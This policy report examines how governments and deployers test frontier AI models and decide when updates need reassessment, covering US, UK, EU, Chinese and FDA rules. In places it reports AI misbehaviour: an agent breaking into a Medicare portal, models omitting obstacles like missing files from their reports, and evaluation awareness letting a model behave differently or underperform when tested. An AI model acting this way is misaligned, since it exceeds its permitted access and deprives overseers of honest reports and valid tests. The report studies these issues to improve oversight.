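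In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such previews "the long-term default" because they keep the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer networks. The objection has some force, since a hospital outside the chosen 20 could not use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems during those 13 days. But attackers could not use it either, and two weeks is a short delay if it gives testers time to find a serious fault. The preview also had no known standard for when it should end. Without one, a company can't plan its release, and an outsider can't tell whether the government was satisfied or merely gave way.

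### The unpublished framework

The framework that the order called for might have supplied that standard. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration finished it by the 1 August deadline, but that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

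Outsiders have seen little of the White House framework for testing AI models. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the freedom of information law and received 132 pages of records that month. The commentator Gary Marcus describes these records in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) and judges that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

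The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret. A company that knew them could train its model to do well on them, or to fail them and stay below the threshold, and some tasks may describe weaknesses in real networks that attackers could exploit. These reasons don't apply to the test procedure. The government could publish when the 30 days begin, whether an update restarts them, and how a company can dispute a result, without helping attackers.

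Keeping the procedure secret also favours the companies that have seen the draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the text published. A small developer may not know whether the rules cover its next model, while its largest competitors can plan for them.

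That disadvantage shrinks if the framework does not apply to such developers. Three people familiar with the policy said that it would exempt models whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). These models do not yet match the best American ones, and many come from Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer for an American review. But once people have copied a model's weights, the provider can no longer take it offline or tighten its safeguards, as it could with a hosted model. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one, and the exemption will be harder to defend as open models improve.

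The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments and leave the final decision to the agencies. It also calls for public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The research centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. However, they are funded by the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would find it harder to contradict the NSA than to resist a company.

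### Britain, New York and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested major models before release, but only because the companies let it. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the institute until American testers had finished (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

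The administration soon changed its mind. By 11 October, American developers were again free to give the institute early access, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters and published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal does not oblige any company to share a model.

Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it as any customer can, but it has lost the chance to influence the release and still needs the company's help to get a version without safeguards. Voluntary access is therefore a weak basis for policy in a country with no leading developer of its own, since a foreign government can interrupt it with a single request. The Americans had a case too, because every additional group with access to an unreleased model is another chance for a leak. Still, a second team may find what the first one missed, and Britain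 and the United States could have tested at the same time without lengthening the schedule.

New York State announced its own testing centre, at Binghamton University, on 10 November 2026. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will test frontier models, do research and train specialists (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). It will use computing power from Empire AI, a state programme (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they endanger privacy (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). Those subjects are closer to an employment service's concerns than the NSA's hacking test is. A statement quoted in Slashdot's *New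 York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) presents the centre as an answer to federal inaction. The centre can test models before release only if companies provide them. Otherwise it will test versions that New Yorkers already use, which is still worth doing but can't prevent the release of a bad version.

Australia is preparing stricter rules for AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and the government did not learn of it until September. A test before release might or might not have revealed that the agent was prone to this. Testing could not have informed the government of the breach any sooner, so the case supports a duty to report incidents at least as strongly as it supports advance testing.

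### Better and worse in one update

Even thorough testing may not give a simple answer about whether a new version is safer. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI compared its new models with GPT-6 Astra on a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. Scores were about the same on most of the tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

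Which of these changes matters depends on what the model is used for. Suppose an applicant's CV fails to load at the employment service. The old version might have reported that it could not open the file, while the new one might score her on the letter alone without mentioning the problem. The new version's tendency to take fewer improper actions is of little use to the service, because a model that only returns scores has few chances to do anything improper. For a company that lets a model send emails and move files, the new version could easily be the better choice.

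OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. An employment service that runs its own software on the API would have to write and test similar instructions. So a government tester who examined GPT-6.2 Astra only in Codex would have reported a smaller problem than the service might face.

A government tester could adopt Chishti and colleagues' separate thresholds, which would prevent a provider from offsetting a failure in honesty with a gain elsewhere. But if applied strictly, they would also block an update that prevents ten serious faults and adds one trivial one. A sensible regulator would set strict limits for the few behaviours it would never accept, and publish the rest of the comparison for deployers to judge.

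### Why a pass can mislead

Time is the most obvious limit on government testing. Measuring a model's time horizon alone takes METR a week or more, and a government tester has to cover several subjects in a month. Attackers can keep trying while the model is in service. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for ways around its safeguards. To match that search in 30 days, a government tester would need about 970 A100s running continuously. OpenAI also had outside experts attack the model by hand, and planned for them to continue during the preview. A government tester can hardly repeat all this work, and would do better to inspect OpenAI's methods and concentrate on attacks the company has not tried.

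A tester may also miss some of what the model can do. OpenAI found that all three GPT-5.6 models got better at hacking tasks the longer it let them reason, and the largest also has a mode that divides the work among several copies. Testing at the default setting would have understated these abilities. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at an attack in one try out of ten, a tester who tries once will most likely see a failure, but an attacker who can check each result can keep trying until one works. Ten independent tries will produce at least one success 65% of the time, and 50 tries will do so more than 99% of the time.

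OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself "under the conditions tested". It added that such thresholds can't capture every way of combining a model with other tools. Test conditions can also raise a model's scores. OpenAI ran one of its hacking benchmarks on an internal service that is faster than the public one, and calculated that some of the runs would have exceeded the time limits at the public service's speed. As with the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3, the scores are harder to compare but probably closer to what an attacker could achieve.

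The provider may also change the model after the test. OpenAI intended to use feedback from the GPT-5.6 preview to reduce unnecessary blocking before the wider release. This was reasonable, but test results for the preview's safeguards would not automatically have applied to those the public got in July. OpenAI's repair of the image bug in GPT-6 Sol is a similar case. To address this, the provider should tell the testers exactly which snapshot and safeguards it is releasing, and the testers should rerun a small part of their tests on launch day. The UK institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear during training and evaluation (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

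A harder problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may alter its behaviour. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of ordinary tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester will see the shortcut in 2% of all tests. If the next version recognises 95%, that rate will fall to 0.5%. The new version would appear to take the shortcut a quarter as often, although its behaviour in ordinary work had not changed. A model could also hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing worse whenever it recognised a test of that skill.

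OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated (Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). Some of the fall in improper actions could therefore come from the model recognising simulated workplaces better. The model was also less open about missing files, which is some evidence against this explanation, because a model that was behaving well only for the examiners should have been more open. But those tests may have been harder to recognise, and the published comparison can't settle whether better recognition explains part of the fall.

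Testers can make their tasks look more like real work. This is easier for the employment service because its 2,000 old applications are real and the model receives them in the same form as new ones, so it has few clues that it is being tested. Someone testing hacking abilities can't attack a real hospital and has to build an imitation. In December 2026 the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it used to be.

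### Evaluators who stay

Several of these weaknesses come from testing one release at a time. An evaluator with standing access can follow a model through training, see late changes as they happen and question the engineers who made them. The evaluator can also examine models that the company uses internally and may never release.

Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and likened them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope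 and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with banks overstates METR's power and independence. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can legally demand records and punish a bank for refusing. The bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, so an evaluator who wants to stay has a reason to be tactful. Six people who share an office with the company's researchers for a year may also adopt the researchers' view of which risks matter.

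Even a "narrow" right to redact can also keep important evidence from readers. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the published version of METR's October assessment. METR's staff had seen that evidence, which makes their conclusions more credible, but readers have to trust METR much as readers of a system card have to trust the company. Requests for delay are a particular problem with models that change often. If OpenAI asked for two months, a report on `chat-latest` might come out after the company had moved the name to another snapshot, as it did twice between June and October.

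Public testers who examine each release have some advantages over embedded evaluators. They can compare every company's models on the same tasks and use classified knowledge of real attacks. They also answer to a government, which is an advantage only as long as the government does not interfere with their findings. A public body could make both kinds of testing more useful by asking embedded evaluators to tell it when a version has changed enough to need retesting. OpenAI's evaluators could do this only if their agreed scope allowed it, and Anthropic would have to accept that METR may speak to the public body before the company can redact anything.

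Relying on such evaluators would also concentrate a good deal of trust in a few organisations. METR works inside both companies, and its chart is already the basis for many official estimates of how fast AI is improving. A blind spot in METR's methods could affect both those estimates and the inspection of two leading developers.

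## Deciding which changes require a new assessment

Even well-staffed testers can't fully examine every version of every model, so governments need *reassessment triggers*, which are rules stating which changes to a model require new testing, documentation or approval. If the triggers are too loose, a changed model stays in use based on a test of an older version. Overly strict triggers make testers spend time on unimportant updates and may lead providers to delay fixing faults to avoid another review.

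### Seven possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a provider could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new name | Announced releases | A new model behind an old alias | Keep the old name |
| Added training compute | Large training runs | Small runs that change behaviour, and everything outside the weights | Stay just under the limit |
| A capability gain | New skills, if the tests cover them | Changes in honesty, tone or fairness | Test at settings that hide the gain |
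| A measured shift in behaviour | Accidental and unannounced changes | Behaviour that the test prompts don't touch | Train the model on the test prompts |
| A changed component | New system prompts, classifiers or routing | Faults that nobody introduced on purpose | Make the change in a part that the rule doesn't list |
| A new use | A general chatbot turned into a hiring tool | A changed model in the same use | Describe the original purpose very broadly |
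| Elapsed time | Slow drift and forgotten systems | Anything between two reviews | Release a big change just after a review |

Names and dates are the easiest to check, but a trigger based on names penalises providers that label their releases honestly. DeepSeek's ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat` would have triggered one review, while a company that gave each of ten releases its own name would have faced ten. Compute is a crude measure of risk, but a provider knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a regulator can prepare before the model exists. Behaviour is much closer to what the public cares about, but someone has to choose what to measure, and testing cannot begin until the new version is running.

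### When an update makes a new model in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for the systems that organisations build with them. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

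The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run and to keep counting afterwards. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in its first training and 2 × 10^24 in later updates would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold during those updates. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it can't cite its safeguards as evidence. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

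A model crosses the threshold only once, so the threshold doesn't help decide which later updates need a review. For those, the Commission looks at the model's "lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Anything the provider later builds from that run counts as the same model. If OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Sol by training GPT-6 Sol further, the two would be one model in EU law, despite their different names. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has a new architecture, so it presumably needed its own pre-training run. It would then be a new model, even though DeepSeek served it for a time under the name `deepseek-v4-flash`.

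This approach stops a provider from escaping its duties by renaming a model, since the documentation and risk assessment have to cover the whole lifecycle. But it also means that no later update by the original provider, however large, automatically counts as a new model. (The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.)

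Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act sorts models into only two groups, with and without systemic risk, and so abandons the principle of matching duties to the size of the risk. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, since a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can hardly be much safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. It applies less to the duties above the threshold, which do vary with the risk.

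### When an outsider changes the model

Many organisations fine-tune a provider's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation that does this becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

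Suppose the original model has 200 billion weights and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token, so the provider would have used about 25 trillion tokens. An outsider then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

| Quantity | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3 × 10^25 |
| One-third line | 10^25 |
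| Line if the outsider can't find out or estimate the original figure | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 6 × 10^18 |

The outsider has used five million tokens and would need over eight trillion more to reach the one-third threshold. But a five-million-token training run can still change how a model refuses requests or flatters its users. Training on Kaplan's 6,000 medical questions changed how two small models answered questions about unneeded resources, and Ibrahim and colleagues made five models less accurate by training them on friendlier replies.

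The rule is easier to defend as a way of allocating responsibility than as a test of whether a model has changed. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters should not have to assess whether the model could help with a cyberattack. The European Commission argues that the original provider can't foresee the effects of a modification above the threshold, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and got disturbing answers from them on unrelated subjects. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

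The guidelines are also open to interpretation. Someone could remove a dangerous model's refusals with a millionth of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold, and a regulator could reasonably call that a significant change in systemic risk. But the modifier's lawyers would certainly cite the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which presents the threshold as the test itself and adds that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

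A provider that keeps its training compute secret can leave customers who modify its model with a much lower threshold. If the original model had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, but a customer who couldn't find out or estimate that figure would face the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24, about 30 times lower. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, it may also be unclear which of them is the modifier. The guidelines leave this to be decided case by case and suggest looking at who controls the weights.

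### What the Code of Practice asks of an update

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains more detailed rules on updates. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign the Code as a way of meeting their duties under the Act.

Signatories agree to two levels of testing. They run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points they choose and justify in advance, such as after a set time, a set amount of training, or the addition of a new tool. They carry out a full assessment before a model first goes on the market. They repeat it whenever they have reason to think their grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, for example because of further training, new tools, more computing per answer, a serious incident or better test methods. If a signatory is making the change deliberately,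 it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

A rule that requires reassessment after a "material" change covers much more than a rule based on compute. A provider that let its model reason for ten times as long might have to reassess it, even without changing any weights. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers under 100 words would almost certainly not require a full assessment, which seems right. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is material.

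Signatories must also update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed. They must send each updated report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, within five business days of approving it, so the office may receive the report after the updated model is already in use. If OpenAI's release of 22 September 2026 had required an updated report, and OpenAI had approved the report that day, it would have been due by 29 September, the day OpenAI released its next model. The office can allow up to 15 business days if the provider promptly sends an interim report.

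The exception for a model that resembles an earlier one has three main conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The model's scores on quick capability tests must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. If a model qualifies, its provider doesn't need outside evaluators or a six-monthly update.

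The last condition discourages providers from looking hard for differences, because a company that hasn't searched can truthfully say it knows of none. The chapter does call for a safety margin to allow for such uncertainty. Small gains could also add up from version to version. The reference model must have been through the full process or gone on sale before the Code appeared, but the chapter doesn't clearly prevent a provider from using a model that qualified by similarity as the reference for the next one. The AI Office could close that gap by requiring that outside evaluators have tested the reference model.

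### When the hiring tool changes

The Code mainly addresses dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, matter more for the employment service. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for filtering job applicants, and concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the employment service were in the EU, it would therefore be a deployer of the model but would count under the Act as the provider of its own scoring system.

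Under the Act, a "substantial modification" to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects whether the system meets those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Providers of hiring systems carry out the assessment themselves, and EU guidance on product law lets them skip tests of anything the change did not affect. California's law on frontier models also refers to "substantially modified" versions.

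Schnurr applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate.

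In the last case, the replacement may not be a substantial modification if the first assessment anticipated new models and set limits on how they could perform. The provider therefore has a reason to define the first assessment as broadly as possible, which is why a regulator should read it closely. The next section covers assessments that plan for changes in this way.

Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. An update makes the first system more accurate, but the second was set up for the old estimates and may now raise alarms at the wrong times. Nobody has modified the second system, and the update to the first was within its approved plan. The definition handles such chains badly because it applies to each system separately.

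Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, as EU authorities have done for medical software. The AI Office is preparing guidelines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the rules for high-risk employment systems now apply from 2 December 2027, so there is some time left. Systems in service by that date get a grace period. In the Act's original wording, the grace period ends when a system's design changes significantly, which gives organisations a reason not to update old systems, even if an update would make them fairer.

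No "substantial modification" rule applies to systems outside the high-risk list. A company could change a companion chatbot's system prompt to make it flatter lonely people without needing a new conformity assessment. Carey calls the gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems a blind spot. The Code narrows this gap somewhat by requiring signatories to take account of system prompts, tools and the products that use their models, but only where a systemic risk is involved.

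### China's filing rules

China places its main duty on services offered to the public rather than on models. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Under the 2022 rules that the measures refer to, a company has ten working days to report a change in the information it filed, which includes the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report.

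Neither text lists a new underlying model as a reason for a new filing. A company that replaced its model would probably have to update its filing if the change made the self-assessment out of date, but this is an inference from the general rule. The update would also come after the change. DeepSeek's V3.1-Terminus was in service for one week, so its successor could have replaced it before any update was due.

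### How many updates would need a review

The Future Society, a nonprofit, reviewed 143 updates that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI announced between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. It published these findings in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* on the OECD's AI site.

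The researchers calculated these percentages by classifying what companies wrote in their change logs, and they didn't measure harm. They sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of risk named in the Act and the Code. A model can count as riskier because more people can reach it, so the launch of a Gemini app for iPhones counts as an update that deserves a thorough review. The figure for safety may be low partly because of what companies choose to announce, since few change logs mention safety-related changes. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of updates out of 143 (87 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%), so the researchers may have counted some updates more than once or left some out.

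The study found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematics than at their first release. Updates can therefore add up to a considerable capability gain even when none of them is a major launch.

The Future Society proposes three levels of review. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to a new platform would get a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. Governments would encourage safety improvements.

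If 61.1% of the 143 updates had needed a comprehensive assessment, the top level, each company would have had about one a month. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to evaluate most systemic risks, so evaluators would hardly have finished one assessment before the next began. Companies could assess several updates together, but finished updates would then have to wait for the rest of the batch.

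A more serious problem is that the levels depend on what the provider thinks it is changing. The study opens with OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI had not intended this, and under this proposal the update could easily have passed as a minor improvement. Safety improvements can also cause harm. A stricter classifier might, for example, start blocking letters in which applicants describe violence. Even the lightest level should therefore include a quick test of behaviour before and after the update.

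### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose a system that relies less on the provider's intentions. It has three kinds of trigger, and more serious changes carry heavier duties.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous skill | Evaluate the model again in full |
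| Drift | A shift beyond a set limit in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing per answer or the program that splits text into tokens | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would have been useful in April 2026, when Anthropic's 100-word instruction made Claude Code worse. Under this system, Anthropic would have had to disclose the instruction but not retest the whole model, and users who noticed worse answers could have compared a date with their own records. However, the proposal is only an outline with illustrative thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours should count and how much drift is too much.

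Providers will probably game the system by making sure that a new version does well on the reference prompts while the model changes elsewhere. Regulators could rotate the tests or let qualified outsiders use secret ones, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. Secret tests also make it harder for honest providers to plan, because they can't check in advance whether an update will trigger a full evaluation. A provider could also split one large change into several small ones, each below the limit, unless the regulator compares every version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

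False alarms would be common if the triggers relied on statistical significance. A provider that tested 50 updates a year for ten kinds of behaviour, at the usual 5% level, would get about 25 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. At the 0.1% level, it would get about one every two years. But the stricter level needs more prompts to detect the same change, and with enough prompts even trivial changes become significant. For example, about 81,000 prompts per version would usually be enough, at the 5% level, to detect a rise in harmful answers from 2.0% to 2.2%, which may not justify a month of someone's work. The trigger should therefore be a change large enough to matter, with significance used only to check that the change is real.

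The burden of constant review is easier to control, because the most frequent trigger requires only a log entry. A provider that edits its system prompt every week would make 52 entries a year, which is tedious but manageable. Full evaluations would remain expensive, and Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist fixed thresholds because they would mean more audits and less freedom to make unannounced updates.

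The design also has a gap because the list of components omits the weights. If a provider trains a model a little further, it doesn't have to tell anyone unless the model's capabilities or its answers to the reference prompts change enough. The simplest fix is to add the weights to the list.

### One update and every trigger

Suppose the employment service accesses its model through an alias, and the provider points that alias at a new snapshot on 2 November. The provider trained this version on 10,000 more examples to make it kinder in conversation. Training the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the service last assessed its scoring system four months ago. When the service runs its 2,000 old applications through the new snapshot, 80 fall below the cut-off and 30 rise above it.

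| Trigger | Does it go off? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New name | No | The alias is the same |
| Added compute | No | The new training took a five-millionth of the original compute |
| Capability gain | No | Benchmark scores have barely moved |
| Shift in behaviour | Only at the service | The provider's prompts show a kinder tone, and only the applications show the lower scores |
| Changed component | No | Only the weights have changed, and they aren't on the list |
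| New use | No | The service still scores applications |
| Elapsed time | No | Neither a six-month nor a yearly limit has passed |

The only trigger met here depends on a test that the service might never have run. EU law might not help. Under the Commission's guidelines, the new snapshot is the same model as the old one. The one-third rule doesn't apply, since no outsider modified the model. The provider could reasonably conclude that a kinder tone doesn't change the systemic risk, in which case the Code would not require a full assessment. The remaining rule, on substantial modification, would apply to the service from December 2027 at the earliest. If the first assessment didn't foresee the change, and many of the 80 applicants who lose a full reading have foreign diplomas, the service would probably need a new conformity assessment. But it can't find out about the diplomas until it has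 run the applications through the new snapshot.

The service therefore needs a quick test to run after almost any change, and a full assessment to run only if the quick test finds something. It should rerun the 2,000 applications after any new snapshot, host or setting, much as signatories of the Code run lighter tests before deciding on a full assessment. The service also needs the provider to announce when an alias moves. If the provider doesn't, a monthly rerun could find the November change by early December, whereas a yearly audit might not find it until the following summer.

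## Approving planned changes in advance

Under the EU's AI Act, a hiring tool that changes might not need a new assessment if the first one covered the change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a detailed procedure for approving planned changes in advance. Vehicle regulators check how manufacturers manage their updates. The employment service could learn from both approaches, although neither was designed for a model that belongs to another company.

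### How the FDA approves a change that nobody has made yet

The maker of an AI-based medical device generally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get that permission in advance. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, in § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't win approval for a poor device by promising to improve it.

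The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the maker describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff advised makers to include only a few specific changes that they can test.

They gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan lets its maker speed up detection, as long as the system still finds enough cancers and doesn't raise too many false alarms. If retraining the model makes processing 20% faster and accuracy holds, the maker can release the new version without applying again. But it has to apply to use the system with a different dose of the accompanying imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

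That system is hypothetical, but Caption Guidance is a real example. It shows nurses and other non-specialists how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it with a change plan in February 2020, almost three years before Congress passed the law.

The FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance described the testing in detail. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change, though it may test again if the cause turns out to have nothing to do with the plan. (The 2025 edition replaced this one. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy.)

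The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says a plan can get improvements to market much sooner if the maker follows it exactly. A maker that departs from its plan could face seizure of its devices or a court injunction.

Many American devices reach the market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing device. The statute also requires a competitor to compare its device with the version that the FDA cleared, not one that the original maker later changed under its plan. This prevents small declines from accumulating through a chain of comparisons that the FDA has never reviewed, a problem that the EU's Code of Practice leaves open.

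### When the device maker doesn't control the model

A change plan works best for a company that retrains its own model. Many generative devices will run on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that usually comes from another company. That company can change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine.

In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about such devices. It had authorised nearly 1,000 AI devices by then, but none used generative AI, MedTech Dive reported. In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA warned that device makers might have very little control over the underlying model, and said it had never authorised a device whose model keeps learning in use. It also cited its existing position on off-the-shelf software, under which the device maker remains responsible for safety despite giving up control of the software.

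The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) reports that the committee called change control plans a useful framework. The committee also wanted applications to include a plan for monitoring the device after release, especially when the maker knew little about the underlying model. When asked about generative devices at the January webinar, FDA staff said the guidance covered them but made no specific recommendations for them.

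The FDA returned to the subject in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which raises questions and possible approaches but does not change policy. The FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model, because the model has no medical purpose of its own. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks how device makers could use contracts and technical controls to detect and respond to updates to someone else's model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the possible requirements for a change range from an internal record to prior FDA permission, with a change plan as one option for changes the maker can anticipate.

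The paper also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the developer of a foundation model would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer telling the FDA what is in its capsules but keeping the recipe from the drug companies that buy them. The file could include a promise to announce updates. However, the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and medical devices are probably a small part of their business.

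Even if a developer keeps this promise, the device maker gets only a warning, and it also needs the old version to keep running while it tests the new one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes now. Innolitics sells consulting to these companies, but the advice is sound, because formal guidance could take years. The FDA first proposed change plans in April 2019 and did not publish its final guidance on them until December 2024.

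### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, covers vehicles whose software can change after approval. In countries that apply it, including the EU's members and Japan, a manufacturer needs *type approval*, official confirmation that a vehicle's design meets the rules. It also needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that it can identify the software in its vehicles, work out which other systems an update might affect, and keep records that an authority can inspect.

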